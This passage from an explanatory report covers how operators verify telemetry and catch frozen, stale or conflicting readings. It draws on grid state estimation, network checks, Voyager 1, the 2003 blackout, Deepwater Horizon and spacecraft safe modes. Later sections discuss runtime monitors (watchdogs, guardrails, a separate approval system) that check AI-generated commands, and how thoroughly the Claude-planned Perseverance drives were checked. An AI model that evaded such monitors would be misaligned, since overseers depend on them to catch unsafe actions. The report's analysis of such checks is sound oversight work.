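Too little change can also be suspicious, because most live measurements vary slightly in the last digit. Testing for this catches frozen sensors, but the test has to account for the sensor's resolution. The battery's temperature sensor reads in steps of 0.5°C, so a healthy one may show the same number for hours.

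### Comparing sensors

If two sensors that measure the same thing disagree, an operator can tell that at least one is wrong, but not which one. With three, the operator can take the middle value. If three gauges on a tank read 48, 49 and 12 bar, the middle value is 48. The average is about 36, which matches none of the gauges and is probably not the true pressure.

The middle value can still be wrong if two of the gauges share a fault. Ice in a pipe that leads to both would be a common-cause failure, and the middle value would then come from one of the two bad gauges.

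### Time stamps

A display can reveal stale data by comparing each value's time stamp with the current time. In the earlier valve example, a value could be up to 25 seconds old if one packet was lost, so the display could turn a value gray once it is 26 seconds old.

A time stamp can reveal a frozen sensor only if it comes from the equipment that takes the measurement. If a computer between the sensor and the control room adds the time stamp instead, it will keep putting new times on the old value after the sensor freezes. A counter that the sensor increases with every sample avoids this problem and doesn't need an accurate clock.

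Time stamps also help with the other tests. Two accurate flow meters can disagree because one reading is a minute older and the flow changed in between, so an operator should compare readings from the same moment.

### A small deliberate action

An operator who doubts a display can make a small change to the system and check whether the display reflects it. For example, switching on a battery heater that draws 2 amperes should raise the current reading by that amount, and switching it off a minute later should lower it again. If the display is frozen, the reading won't change. Repeating the test at irregular times makes it unlikely that some other change on board produced the same pattern.

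Similarly, the 2024 paper by Krentsel and colleagues proposes that routers in a computer network periodically send a small test message across a link, because a router may report that the link is up when a software bug prevents traffic from crossing it. Editing a speed restriction on the Cambrian line's terminal would have been a similar test.

An operator can test telemetry by commanding an action and checking that the display shows the expected response. The action has to be reversible, harmless, and large enough to stand out from normal variation, which rules out the test for some equipment, such as explosive bolts. If no response appears, something between the command and the display has failed, but the test doesn't identify what.

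### Checking readings against physical laws

Suppose a meter on the pipe carrying water into a junction reads 75 liters per minute, and a meter on the pipe carrying it out reads 90. Both values are within the normal range, and each may have been steady for hours. But more water can't leave the junction than enters it, so either at least one reading is wrong or the operator misunderstands the junction.

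The operator's model of the junction could be wrong if it omits a third pipe without a meter or a small tank that is emptying. A tank would have to be losing 15 liters per minute to explain the difference, which a level gauge could confirm. The operator should rule out both possibilities before replacing a meter.

The size of the mismatch matters too, because no meter is exact. If each meter has a typical error (standard deviation) of 2 liters per minute, the difference between them has a typical error of √(2² + 2²), or about 2.8. A difference of 3 would therefore be unremarkable, but a difference of 15 is 5.3 times the typical error, so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

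### State estimation

Power-grid operators apply the same idea to all their readings at once, using a method known as state estimation. Salehi Dobakhshari, Terzija and Azizi (2022), in *Normalized Deleted Residual Test for Identifying Interacting Bad Data*, set out the usual version. A model of the grid predicts every reading from a smaller set of unknowns, the voltage and phase angle at each substation. Software then finds the values of the unknowns that best fit the readings, by minimizing

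sum of (reading − predicted reading)² ÷ (meter's typical error)²

so that accurate meters count for more. The difference left over between a reading and its prediction is the reading's residual.

A large residual suggests a bad reading, but the software must first put residuals on a common scale by dividing each one by the meter's typical error times √S. S, a number between 0 and 1, accounts for the fact that each reading shifts the estimate toward itself, which makes its own residual smaller.

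In the example of the two water meters, the only unknown is the flow through the junction, and its best estimate is the average of the two readings, 82.5. The residuals are −7.5 and +7.5, and S is 1/2 for both, so each normalized residual has a magnitude of 7.5 ÷ (2 × √½) = 5.3. Because the magnitudes are equal, the software can detect that something is wrong but can't determine which meter is at fault.

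Now suppose there is a third meter farther along the outgoing pipe, and it reads 76. The estimate becomes 80.3, and S is 2/3.

| Meter | Reading | Residual | Normalized residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming pipe | 75 | −5.3 | 3.3 |
| Outgoing pipe, near the junction | 90 | +9.7 | 5.9 |
| Outgoing pipe, farther along | 76 | −4.3 | 2.7 |

The usual threshold for a normalized residual is 3. The incoming meter's residual exceeds it, although the meter is working correctly, because the bad reading has pulled the estimate upward. Software therefore removes only the reading with the largest normalized residual and calculates again. Without the reading of 90, the estimate is 75.5, and both remaining normalized residuals fall to about 0.35. *JuliaGrid* (2025), a paper on open-source software for analyzing power grids, describes the same rule for removing a reading.

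With a single meter, the estimate would equal the reading, so the residual would always be zero. This method therefore cannot test a reading that cannot be predicted from other data in the system, however sophisticated the software.

A threshold of 3 also produces false alarms. If errors follow a normal distribution, a healthy meter exceeds it about 0.3 percent of the time, so a grid with 1,000 readings would produce about three false alarms each time the software ran. Grid software usually tests first whether the residuals are too large as a group, and looks for the faulty reading only if they are.

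### Errors that fit the model

The test measures whether readings agree with each other and with the model. If all three water meters read 20 percent too high, they will still agree, and every residual will be close to zero. If two meters read 90 and only the incoming meter correctly reads 75, the incoming meter will have the largest normalized residual, about 6.1. The software will then remove the correct reading and keep the two wrong ones, which agree with each other.

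Salehi Dobakhshari and colleagues give an example of a three-substation grid in which two meters at the third substation read too high by the same amount. One measures the power entering the substation from outside, and the other measures the power it sends along a line to the second substation, so the totals at the third substation still balance. The largest normalized residual, 5.8, belongs to a correct meter at the other end of the line. The bad meter on that line has the second largest, 5.6.

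The proposed remedy is to leave out each suspect reading in turn and recalculate. Once the first bad reading is gone, no remaining reading agrees with the second, and its normalized residual rises to 7.7, the largest in the set. The method assumes that bad readings interact at most in pairs. It would not detect a complete set of consistent readings forged by someone who knew the model, or a calibration error shared by every meter.

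The model can also be wrong when the readings are right. It lists which lines are connected, and if that list is out of date, the software may not find a solution. This happened on August 14, 2003, the day of the blackout described below. According to the official investigation, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*, a line in Ohio tripped at 14:02. The loss barely affected the part of the grid where the trouble was developing, but it contributed to the failure of the state estimator at MISO, the regional coordinator, and MISO could not fully recognize the danger until 16:04.

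### How closely should the readings agree?

Thresholds have to come from measurements of normal operation, because even a healthy system breaks these rules slightly. For CrossCheck, Krentsel and colleagues measured how well several rules held on a large working network:

| What should match | How closely it matched |
|---|---|
| Whether a link is up, according to the routers at each end | Agreed 99.98% of the time |
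| Data sent from one end of a link and received at the other | Within 4% on 95% of links |
| Total data entering and leaving a router | Within 0.21% for 95% of routers |
| Traffic predicted from demand and routes, and traffic measured on the link | Within 15.3% on 95% of links |

A 3 percent mismatch would be normal between the two ends of a link but very unusual inside one router. The last rule is the loosest mainly because routes may change while the software is collecting the data.

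CrossCheck also uses the pattern of mismatches to distinguish a faulty counter from a wrong estimate of demand. A faulty counter on one router causes mismatches only on the links around it, while a wrong demand estimate causes them along the traffic's whole route. The software repairs isolated errors by taking a vote among several estimates of each link's traffic, including some calculated from neighboring links. It then raises an alarm only if too many links still disagree with the demand estimate.

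A vote can give the wrong answer if a link's two routers and their neighbors all have the same software bug, because their wrong counts can outvote the one correct estimate. CrossCheck reduces this risk by first settling the links with the most certain values, then using those values to help settle the rest. It also draws on different kinds of signals, such as counters, link status and routing tables. Among the major outages on a single network over five years, the researchers found none in which bugs had affected two of these kinds of signals at once.

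### How likely is it that an alarm is real?

Suppose a fault is present in 1 of every 1,000 checks. A sensor detects 99 percent of faults and gives a false alarm in 1 percent of the checks where nothing is wrong. When this sensor gives an alarm, the chance that the fault is real is only about 9 percent.

In 100,000 checks, there will be 100 faults, and the sensor will detect 99 of them. In the other 99,900 checks, it will give 999 false alarms. Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms are real:

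99 ÷ (99 + 999) = 0.09

A second, fully independent sensor with the same accuracy will also raise an alarm for about 98 of the 99 real faults but only about 10 of the 999 false alarms, so the probability of a fault after two alarms is 98 ÷ 108, or about 91 percent.

The calculation depends on the two sensors giving false alarms for unrelated reasons. If a tenth of each sensor's false alarms come from a cause that also affects the other, such as electrical noise on a shared cable, the second sensor will confirm about 108 false alarms instead of 10. The probability that a confirmed alarm is a real fault then falls from 91 percent to just under half. If the sensors share half of their false alarms, it falls to 16 percent.

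If the first sensor gives an alarm and the second is working but stays silent, the two results cancel out and the probability of a fault returns to 1 in 1,000. A sensor with a broken wire would be silent whether or not there was a fault, so its silence isn't evidence against one, and the probability stays at 9 percent. Before using a silent sensor to dismiss an alarm, an operator needs evidence that the sensor could have responded.

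The starting fault rate of 1 in 1,000 matters as much as the sensor's accuracy. If the equipment has just been through a violent launch and faults are present in 1 of every 20 checks, a single alarm from the same sensor is about 84 percent likely to be real. Operators seldom know these figures precisely, but even a rough estimate lets them judge whether to take another measurement or respond immediately.

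### Voyager 1's impossible readings

In May 2022, NASA's Voyager 1 spacecraft was 23.3 billion kilometers from Earth and sending invalid data from its attitude control system, which keeps its antenna pointed at Earth. JPL's *Engineers Investigating NASA's Voyager 1 Telemetry Data* (2022) reported that some of the data seemed random and some did not match any state the system could be in.

If accurate, such readings could have meant that the spacecraft was losing control of its orientation. But its radio signal had not weakened. An antenna of Voyager's size sends a beam so narrow that pointing it about a third of a degree away from Earth would cut the signal by roughly half. The signal strength was therefore an effect check on the attitude control system, and receivers on Earth measured it without using the suspect data.

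Voyager 1 was also still carrying out commands and returning scientific data, and its onboard fault protection had not put it into safe mode. The absence of safe mode is weaker evidence than the signal, because fault protection may also not trigger if it has failed or doesn't monitor the affected part. However, the signal could not show whether the spacecraft was slowly rotating around the line from its antenna to Earth.

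That August, JPL's *Engineers Solve Data Glitch on NASA’s Voyager 1* (2022) reported that the attitude control system had begun sending its telemetry through an onboard computer that had stopped working years earlier, and that this computer had corrupted the data. When engineers suspected this, they tried the low-risk fix of commanding the system to use the right computer again, which restored the telemetry. They did not yet know why the system had switched computers, but they thought another computer had probably issued a faulty command.

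When readings make no sense but an independent measurement shows that the equipment still works, the operator should investigate the data path before trying to correct the equipment. The Voyager 1 case supports this rule. A command to turn the spacecraft back toward Earth could have turned a working antenna away, and the team would have waited almost two days to see the result because signals took more than 20 hours to travel each way.

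### The alarms that stopped in Ohio

The alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio electric utility, failed shortly after 14:14 on August 14, 2003. The program appears to have stalled while processing an alarm, and new data piled up until its memory buffer overflowed. The control room received no more alarms, and the operators had no indication that the alarms had stopped. Two hours later, a blackout spread across parts of the northeastern United States and Canada, leaving about 50 million people without power.

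The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force found that most of FirstEnergy's grid measurements were still valid, and that the company's computers were still collecting them and passing them to neighboring organizations. FirstEnergy's operators could have scanned the readings by hand, screen by screen, if they had known they needed to.

When the main server failed at 14:41, its software, including the stalled alarm program, moved automatically to the backup computer, which failed 13 minutes later. Automatic pages alerted the company's computer staff, who did not tell the control room. The staff restarted the main server at 15:08, and its diagnostics showed every expected process running, but the alarm program was still frozen. In this report's terms, the diagnostics were a completion report. Nobody made an effect check, such as asking the operators whether alarms were working again.

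Some paper charts in the control room also showed stale data. The paper kept moving, but the pens drew a flat line at the last valid value. The investigators found no sign that any operator noticed. Moving paper makes a chart look live at a glance, much as a running clock would make a frozen screen look live.

People outside the control room also warned the operators. At 14:32, the neighboring utility AEP called about a line that had tripped and reconnected five minutes earlier, but FirstEnergy had no alarm or record of it. Calls followed from MISO, from another grid operator and from FirstEnergy's own field staff. The operators relied on their outdated information and discounted these reports. Trusting a system over conflicting evidence is often called automation bias, which a later section covers.

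This case supports treating the absence of alarms as evidence that nothing is wrong only when the alarm system is known to have worked recently. A monitoring program could send a test alarm every few minutes and alert the operators by a separate route if the test alarm did not appear. When a caller with separate measurements contradicts a display that shows no alarms, the operator should test the display before dismissing the caller. Here, the operator could have started by looking up the current reading for the line in question.

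An unusually long silence can also suggest that the alarm system has failed. Suppose a control room normally receives six alarms an hour at random times, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the alarm system has failed. A working system would be silent for a whole hour only about 0.25 percent of the time. After an hour of silence, the chance that the system has failed is about 29 percent, and after 90 minutes it is about 89 percent. Real alarms tend to come in clusters, so the actual chances of failure would be lower, but software could still use this calculation to warn operators about an unusual silence.

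The software failure alone does not explain the blackout. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), the North American grid reliability organization's final report, rejected "the alarm processor failed" as a cause and placed responsibility on the decisions of people and organizations. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Causes of the August 14th Blackout* similarly listed as a cause FirstEnergy's lack of procedures for keeping operators aware of whether their monitoring tools worked.

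### Two pressures on Deepwater Horizon

On April 20, 2010, the crew of the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon tested whether the cement at the bottom of the Macondo well, in the Gulf of Mexico, was holding back oil and gas. They used a negative-pressure test, a deliberate action with a visible effect. gCaptain's *How AUVs Are Used To Spot Oil Plumes After A Spill* describes how the crew replaces heavy drilling mud with lighter seawater, which reduces the pressure on the well. If the well is sealed, nothing should flow and the pressure should stay at zero. If it leaks, fluid will enter the well.

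The crew could measure pressure through the drill pipe, which ran down the middle, and through the kill line, a separate pipe alongside it. *Negative Test Protocols*, from the US offshore safety regulator BSEE, includes testimony that both contained seawater and should have shown the same pressure from the same depth. But a congressional document quoted in Emptywheel's *BP Fixed a Negative Pressure Test Before the Well Blew* (2010) records 1,400 psi (about 97 bar) on the drill pipe and 0 on the kill line. A senior BP executive later told congressional staff that this result was unsatisfactory.

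BP's supervisors on the rig moved the test to the kill line and watched it for 30 minutes. Nothing flowed, and at about 7:55 p.m. they declared the test a success. The rig's crew agreed. The drill pipe still showed 1,400 psi, according to the court opinion quoted in Morrow & Sheppard's *Deepwater Horizon Retrospective, Part II*. The well blew out that night, and 11 people died.

The Oil & Gas Journal's *Several immediate causes contributed to Macondo blowout* reports that the presidential commission on the disaster found that the pressure data had shown fluid entering the well. The commission also noted that spacer, a thick fluid pumped between the mud and the seawater, may have clogged the kill line. If so, the line would have shown zero pressure whether or not the well was sealed, and watching it for longer would not have helped the crew tell the difference.

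A leaking well with a clogged kill line explains both the zero pressure on the kill line and the 1,400 psi on the drill pipe, while a sealed well explains only the zero. Even without knowing which gauge was right, the crew could see that two connected pipes should not differ by 1,400 psi and that they had not yet explained the difference.

When readings conflict, an operator should not accept the reassuring one until a tested explanation accounts for the other. This matters most before a step that is hard to reverse, such as removing the rest of the heavy mud that was holding back the well's pressure. Following this rule might have delayed the rig's work by some hours if the high reading had turned out to be false.

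The Hill's *Gulf spill investigators wonder why rig workers didn’t raise alarm over test* reported commission investigator Sean Grimsley's view that neither the industry nor the government had rules for running and interpreting the test. He also said there was no evidence that anyone on the rig had raised concerns about it with officials onshore. With a written limit, such as "any pressure on either pipe is a failure", the crew would not have had to choose between the gauges.

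### John Glenn's heat shield

The opposite mistake, acting on a false signal, can also be dangerous. On February 20, 1962, John Glenn was beginning his second orbit when controllers saw a signal that his capsule's landing bag had deployed. The bag sat behind the heat shield and was supposed to inflate only before splashdown. If it had deployed, the shield was loose, and Glenn would probably burn up during re-entry.

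NASA says that engineers assumed the signal was false. They had Glenn check that the landing bag switch was off, and later asked him to move it to automatic to see whether a warning light came on. The light stayed off, which was further evidence that the shield was secure. But nobody could inspect the shield, and in the flight transcript published by Spacelog, a controller tells Glenn that "we are not sure whether or not your landing bag has deployed."

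The controllers decided to keep the retropack on, hoping its straps would hold the heat shield in place if it was loose. The retropack was a package of small rockets strapped over the shield. It slowed the capsule for re-entry, and Glenn would normally have jettisoned it afterwards. The National Archives' *Astronaut John Glenn and the Friendship 7 Mission* describes Glenn watching large burning pieces fly past his window, unsure whether they came from the pack or the shield.

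The shield held, and it had been secure all along. According to AmericaSpace's *Americans in Orbit* (2013), investigators found that the switch meant to detect the bag's deployment had a loose stem that broke the electrical contact when it moved. Flight director Chris Kraft resolved never again to agree to a re-entry with the pack on, because the pack could have damaged a sound shield as it broke apart.

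Whether the controllers made the right choice depends on how those risks compared. Suppose that a loose shield without the pack is always fatal, that the pack would save half of the astronauts with a loose shield, and that keeping it on would kill 1 in 200 of those with a sound one. These figures are invented. If p is the probability that the shield is loose, keeping the pack saves more lives than it costs when:

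p × 0.5 > (1 − p) × 0.005

This is true whenever p is above about 1 percent. A single alarm from the sensor in the earlier example, which means a 9 percent chance of a real fault, would easily justify keeping the pack on. If a second check had lowered that probability to 1 in 1,000, it would be safer to drop the pack.

Glenn's flight supports the rule that operators should compare the harm of ignoring a true signal with the harm of responding to a false one. It can be right to act on a signal that is probably false. But operators need to scrutinize the response as closely as the fault, and a good outcome on one flight is not enough to show that the choice was right.

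### What it costs to treat every doubtful reading as real

Few responses are as risky as Glenn's re-entry, but the time lost to frequent false alarms adds up. If operators shut the equipment down for half an hour after each of the 1,098 alarms in the earlier example, they would lose 549 hours, about 500 of them to false alarms. They would probably start ignoring the alarms long before they lost that much time.

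Krentsel and colleagues make this argument for networks, where controllers make new decisions every few minutes. With a check every five minutes, a false-alarm rate of 1 percent would mean about three false alarms a day, which they consider unacceptable. They therefore tuned CrossCheck to avoid false alarms. They recorded the share of links that agreed with the demand estimate during two weeks of normal operation on one network, then set the alarm threshold at 71.4 percent, just below the lowest share recorded.

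CrossCheck ran for four weeks on a working network, where it could raise alarms but not intervene. It gave no false alarms under normal operation and caught the only known incident, but one incident is very little evidence of how many it would miss. In simulations, it detected every case in which the demand estimate was wrong by 5 percent or more, though simulated errors may be easier to find than real ones.

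Operators can match their response to the strength of the evidence. Taking another sample, checking a second sensor or trying a small reversible action takes little effort, so even a weak alarm justifies it. Postponing an irreversible step usually causes only a delay. A response with serious risks calls for a higher probability that the telemetry is wrong, unless waiting would be worse.

Automatic systems also need a rule for what to use when they reject a reading. In their 2024 paper, Krentsel and colleagues suggest that a controller could temporarily return to its last accepted input or call an engineer, and they leave the choice to operators. The last accepted input may work well for a few minutes, but it is stale data, so it needs a time limit, and the display should show that it is old.

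## What can be verified when the link is slow or absent?

Controllers can check a plan before they send it and determine what happened once data returns, but only onboard equipment can check the system's work in time to affect it. Longer delays and blackouts leave more of the checking to that equipment.

A radio signal takes 4 to 24 minutes to travel one way between Earth and Mars, depending on the planets' positions, according to The Ticker's *AI guides Perseverance rover on Mars*. The upper figure is slightly high, because light covers the greatest distance between the planets, about 400 million kilometers, in just over 22 minutes. A controller who sends a command therefore waits at least 8 minutes, and sometimes about 45, to see its effect.

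Near the Moon the delay is short, but the link can disappear. On April 6, 2026, the Artemis II mission took four astronauts around the far side of the Moon in NASA's Orion spacecraft. NASA's *Artemis II Flight Day 6* lists a planned blackout of about 40 minutes, from 6:44 to 7:25 p.m. Eastern time, while the Moon blocked the radio signals. Orion made its closest approach to the Moon at 7:00 and reached its greatest distance from Earth at 7:02, when it was 252,756 miles away, a distance a radio signal covers in 1.4 seconds. Both events happened during the blackout, so nobody on Earth could receive a signal from Orion at either time.

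Links also fail without warning. NASA's *Artemis II Flight Day 9* (2026) reports that the link from Orion to the ground dropped during a change of data rate, about two hours before an engine burn. Controllers restored two-way communications and then resumed preparing for the burn. NASA also reported that on launch day, just after another burn, the ground was briefly unable to receive data from the crew or spacecraft. A plan that depends on the ground seeing a result at a particular minute can fail for reasons unrelated to the spacecraft's condition.

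Operators divide verification into checks before sending commands, onboard checks during execution, and state reconciliation, which compares the system's expected and actual states after a gap in contact.

### The Perseverance drives planned with Claude

NASA's Mars rovers depend heavily on checks made before commands are sent. For 28 years, human drivers have studied images and status data and marked out each route with waypoints, fixed locations usually no more than 100 meters apart where the rover takes up a new set of instructions. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) describes drives on December 8 and 10, 2025, in which the Perseverance rover followed waypoints chosen by an AI model. JPL, which runs the rover for NASA, worked with the AI company Anthropic and used its Claude models.

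Mars was then about 362 million kilometers away, so a radio signal took about 20 minutes to travel between the planets. The second drive covered 246 meters in two and a half hours, an average of 1.6 meters per minute. Even with a continuous link, a driver would have seen a hazard 20 minutes late, and a command to stop would have taken another 20 minutes to arrive. In those 40 minutes, the rover would have moved about 66 meters.

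Claude planned the Mars rover's route using orbital images and terrain-slope data. It identified bedrock, boulder fields, sand ripples and other features, then produced a continuous path with waypoints. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* adds that JPL's engineers first gave Claude data and experience from years of driving the rover. Claude built the path from ten-meter segments, criticized and revised its own waypoints, and wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language, a format JPL developed for earlier rovers. The self-criticism may have improved the route, but it was a weak second check because Claude could easily misread the same feature twice.

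Engineers then ran the commands through a digital twin, a software replica of the rover. The replica takes in the same commands as the real rover and calculates the telemetry that should result, so engineers can check for a rejected command or an unsafe value before sending the plan. JPL says the engineers did this to make sure the AI's instructions were fully compatible with the rover's flight software, and that they verified more than 500,000 telemetry variables. Anthropic describes the simulation more broadly, as a check on the rover's projected positions and on hazards along the route.

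The rover's drivers also reviewed the plans and made what Anthropic calls minor changes. At one narrow corridor, ground-level pictures that Claude had not seen showed the sand ripples on either side more clearly, and the drivers divided the route more precisely than Claude had. So JPL's statement that the AI used the same imagery and data as human planners can't be true of everything the drivers looked at.

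People also set other parts of the second drive. According to NASA's *Mapping Perseverance's Route With AI*, the drivers planned its opening stretch themselves, using the rover's images of the ground ahead. The plan also included "keep-in zones", areas the rover's self-driving software had to stay within when choosing a path. That software, which predates the trial, steers around obstacles between waypoints.

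Perseverance drove 210 meters on December 8 and 246 meters on December 10. JPL wrote in its summary that the team used AI to create a safe route "without the input of human route planners". That description fits the first draft of the waypoints better than the plan sent to Mars.

### What the trial did not test

The trial did not measure how good the checks were. Neither JPL nor Anthropic reports a route that the digital twin rejected, and neither mentions planting a dangerous route to see whether the engineers would catch it. The figure of 500,000 variables doesn't measure this either, because all the values came from one model of the rover, and one wrong assumption in it could affect thousands of them together.

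The ground is probably the hardest thing to model. A simulation can show that the rover will tilt by 12 degrees on a slope of known shape, but it needs an assumption about how firmly the sand will hold the wheels. In 2009 the Spirit rover drove into a sand trap and never got out. If a route planner and a simulator use the same map from orbit, neither will include a hazard that the map leaves out. The drivers' pictures were valuable because they came from a different camera in a different place.

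Two successful drives are also very little evidence of reliability. A planner whose routes failed one time in five would still succeed on both drives 64 percent of the time. According to Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the result, the engineers estimate that this method will halve route-planning time. That is a forecast, and the trial included no comparable drives planned by people alone.

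Claude also did its work on Earth before each drive, and people reviewed the result, so the drives do not show that a model could safely replan on Mars while the rover was moving. The evidence that the drives succeeded came from the rover's data, so they also do not show how accurately AI agents report on their own work, which a later section covers.

### Preconditions and limits

Once controllers have sent a plan, they can supervise it only through tests that engineers wrote in advance. One such test is a precondition, which must pass before a step begins. For the battery heater in the earlier example, onboard software might require the heater to be off and the battery to be colder than 5°C. If either test fails, the software skips the step or stops the whole sequence.

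The software should check a step's preconditions against measurements instead of the log. If step 4 requires a closed valve, for example, it should check the valve's position or the pressure beyond it. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Foundation Models for Autonomous Space Robotics*, a review of large AI models for robots in space, that a planner needs feedback that distinguishes an attempted action from a completed one. They add that an error in whatever detects success can mislead the planner.

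Limits, such as the keep-in zones, apply while a step is running. Rover drivers can also limit tilt, motor current and drive time. A rover can check its progress by comparing how far its wheels have turned with how far it has moved according to its cameras. If the wheels have turned through 10 meters but the pictures show only 4 meters of movement, 60 percent of the motion has been lost to slipping. A rule to stop at 60 percent slip would end the drive while the rover might still be able to back out. The rover does this effect check itself because controllers on the ground would see the result too late.

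Some problems develop too fast for help from Earth. On the Peregrine lander, the oxidizer tank sensors reached their maximum reading less than 90 seconds after the valve started leaking. Wang and colleagues recommend deciding beforehand who may approve or cancel an action, and what a robot may do by itself when help from the ground doesn't arrive by a deadline. They call for bounded authority, meaning the robot can act alone only within set limits.

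When an AI model chooses the actions, engineers can put a separate program between the model and the equipment. The US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) tested two kinds during a flight in which a neural network controlled a satellite. "Watchdogs" detect when the network is approaching a situation in which nobody has verified it, so that a backup system can take over. "Guardrails" monitor the satellite's state and the network's outputs, and intervene near a safety boundary. Both ran in shadow mode on this flight, which means they computed their responses but could not carry them out. Engineers could see how each would have responded, but not whether the intervention would have improved the satellite's state.

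Shield AI (2026), a defense company, reports a similar arrangement with live commands. In 24 hours, a satellite carried out 189 commands that the company's Hivemind software had generated and a separate system called SAFE had approved. It would take a test with planted errors to find out how many bad commands SAFE would have let through, since that can't be determined from the number it approved.

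A spacecraft can also carry its own digital twin. Underwood, Figueroa and colleagues describe ASTRA, a NASA technology demonstration in orbit with onboard digital twins and anomaly detection. Such a twin can compare predicted with measured values within seconds, without a link. But any mistake in the model is then on the spacecraft too, where operators on the ground may find it harder to notice.

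### Safe mode

If onboard software finds a problem it cannot fix, it can put the spacecraft into safe mode. The spacecraft then stops its scheduled work, switches off nonessential equipment, keeps itself powered and warm, turns an antenna toward Earth and waits for instructions. An urgent problem can then wait days for an answer, as long as the spacecraft still has power.

NASA's New Horizons probe went into safe mode on July 4, 2015, ten days before it was due to fly past Pluto. Compressing images while storing the flyby commands had overloaded its main computer. Onboard software switched to the backup computer and restored contact with Earth after about 80 minutes. Signals took about four and a half hours each way, so each exchange took about nine hours. The probe resumed its planned observations on July 7.

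A three-day delay was acceptable for New Horizons, but it would not have been during the flyby. For the flyby, controllers set the onboard software to recover from a fault and continue with the schedule instead of waiting. Otherwise, the probe would have passed Pluto before anyone on Earth knew there was a problem. Engineers have to make this choice for each phase of a mission, because waiting is safe only if nothing important will happen in the meantime.

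A broken temperature sensor can also trigger safe mode by mistake on an otherwise healthy spacecraft. If a mission loses three days of observations to each false alarm, ten a year would mean losing a month.

### A tone instead of telemetry

A spacecraft on a long cruise usually has nothing to report. Confirming this with full telemetry takes hours on large antennas that dozens of missions share. With beacon monitoring, the spacecraft checks its own data and sends a simple radio tone that summarizes the result.

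NASA tested the idea on Deep Space 1, a technology demonstration launched in October 1998. It had four tones:

| Tone | Meaning | What the ground does |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Everything is working as expected | Nothing |
| Interesting | Something unusual but not urgent has happened | Arranges a telemetry contact when convenient |
| Important | The condition may get worse, or data may be lost | Makes contact within a set time |
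| Urgent | The spacecraft cannot recover from a fault by itself | Makes contact immediately |
| No tone | The spacecraft, its antenna pointing, the tone system or the receiver may have failed | Investigates |

Sending one of four tones conveys only two bits. A receiver can add up the energy of a steady tone over many minutes, so it can detect a signal far too weak for ordinary telemetry. A smaller antenna may be enough, and the contact can be short. Deep Space 1 also summarized its engineering data on board, so that if a tone indicated that contact was needed, controllers could start with the unusual readings instead of weeks of normal ones.

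New Horizons later relied on beacon monitoring during its journey to Pluto. It spent 1,873 days in hibernation between 2007 and 2014, spread over 18 periods, with most of its equipment switched off. Each week it sent a tone, either "green" for healthy or "red" for a problem, and controllers woke it about twice a year for more thorough checks.

As a hypothetical example, if a weekly telemetry contact took eight hours and a tone took half an hour, then over 1,873 days (about 268 weeks) telemetry would use about 2,140 hours of antenna time and tones about 134. Even with a few hundred hours added for the periodic checks, using tones would save the mission well over 1,500 hours.

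When a spacecraft sends only a status tone, the ground loses most of its means of checking the spacecraft's condition. A controller with telemetry can compare pressure with temperature, or heater current with the battery's warming, and notice something that the onboard software missed. Like a completion report, a green tone conveys only the software's own assessment, in this case of the whole spacecraft.

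The signal still provides some independent evidence. If a tone arrives, the transmitter has power and the antenna is pointing roughly the right way. Receivers on Earth can also measure the tone's strength, as they did when Voyager 1's telemetry made no sense. An unexpected shift in the tone's frequency reveals a change in speed. These checks would not expose a slow leak or a failing instrument.

The chance of an undetected problem also grows over a run of green tones. Suppose a problem begins in 1 week out of 100, and the software fails to recognize a tenth of problems. The chance that an unrecognized problem begins in any given week is 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001. After 26 weeks of green tones, the chance that at least one has begun is 1 − 0.999²⁶, or about 2.6 percent. The latest green tone does little to lower it, because software that missed a fault in week 3 will probably still miss it in week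 26. Periodic checks of full telemetry can find such a fault, so the mission should set the interval between checks by how long it could tolerate an undetected fault.

The tone also has to fail in a recognizable way. A transmitter that repeats its last tone could stay green after the health software has stopped, as the Cambrian line's flags did. A safer design would have the health software renew the green tone every few minutes, and the transmitter change or drop the tone if the renewal doesn't come.

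### Reconciling a spacecraft's state after a blackout

Suppose a spacecraft passes behind a planet at 12:00 and comes back into contact at 12:40. It is in shadow the whole time, so it runs on its battery, which holds 900 watt-hours at the start. Its basic equipment draws 300 watts, the battery heater another 56, and a camera another 60.

The controller starts by comparing the list of commands with the spacecraft's event log:

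| Time | Command list | Event log | Extra energy if the log is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:05 | Heater on | Completed | |
| 12:10 | Camera on | Completed | |
| 12:20 | Camera off | Completed | 60 W for 10 minutes = 10 Wh |
| 12:35 | Heater off | Completed | 56 W for 30 minutes = 28 Wh |

The two agree, but before relying on this, the controller should check that the log is complete. If the entries are numbered, a missing number reveals a lost entry. A computer restart would matter more than a lost entry, because it could have erased settings that the controller assumes are still there. The log may also record events that no command caused, such as onboard fault protection switching to a backup unit. Commands written for the main unit would then go to equipment that is off.

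The next step is to predict the battery's charge. The basic equipment uses 300 watts for 40 minutes, or 200 watt-hours, so at 12:40 the battery should hold:

900 − 200 − 10 − 28 = 662 Wh

Telemetry gives 642 watt-hours, 20 too low. If each of the two battery readings has a typical error of 4 watt-hours, their difference has a typical error of about 5.7, by the same calculation as for the two water meters. The shortfall is 3.5 times that, so measurement error is unlikely to explain it.

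A camera that stayed on after 12:20 would have used 60 watts for 20 minutes, or 20 watt-hours. Other causes would also fit, such as an unknown 30-watt load throughout the blackout or a battery that is losing capacity. The present power draw helps distinguish them. If it is 360 watts instead of 300, something that uses 60 watts is still running, most likely the camera. The controller can then send "camera off" again and use the confirmation methods described earlier to check for a 60-watt drop. If the draw is already 300 watts, the camera is probably off now, and the controller has to keep looking for the cause.

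The controller should do all this before sending the next day's commands. Otherwise the camera would drain another 40 watt-hours from the battery during every 40-minute shadow, and the next day's plan would be based on more charge than the battery has.

An energy total that matches the prediction is weaker evidence than one that doesn't, because errors can cancel out. Suppose the heater never came on, which saves 28 watt-hours, and the camera stayed on, which uses an extra 20. The battery would hold 670 watt-hours, only 8 more than predicted, and the controller would probably accept both false entries in the log. The battery's temperature would show that the heater had stayed off. A 10-kilogram battery should warm by up to 10°C in half an hour at 56 watts, and this one would not have warmed at all. A few measurements that respond to different commands are therefore more useful than one precise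 total.

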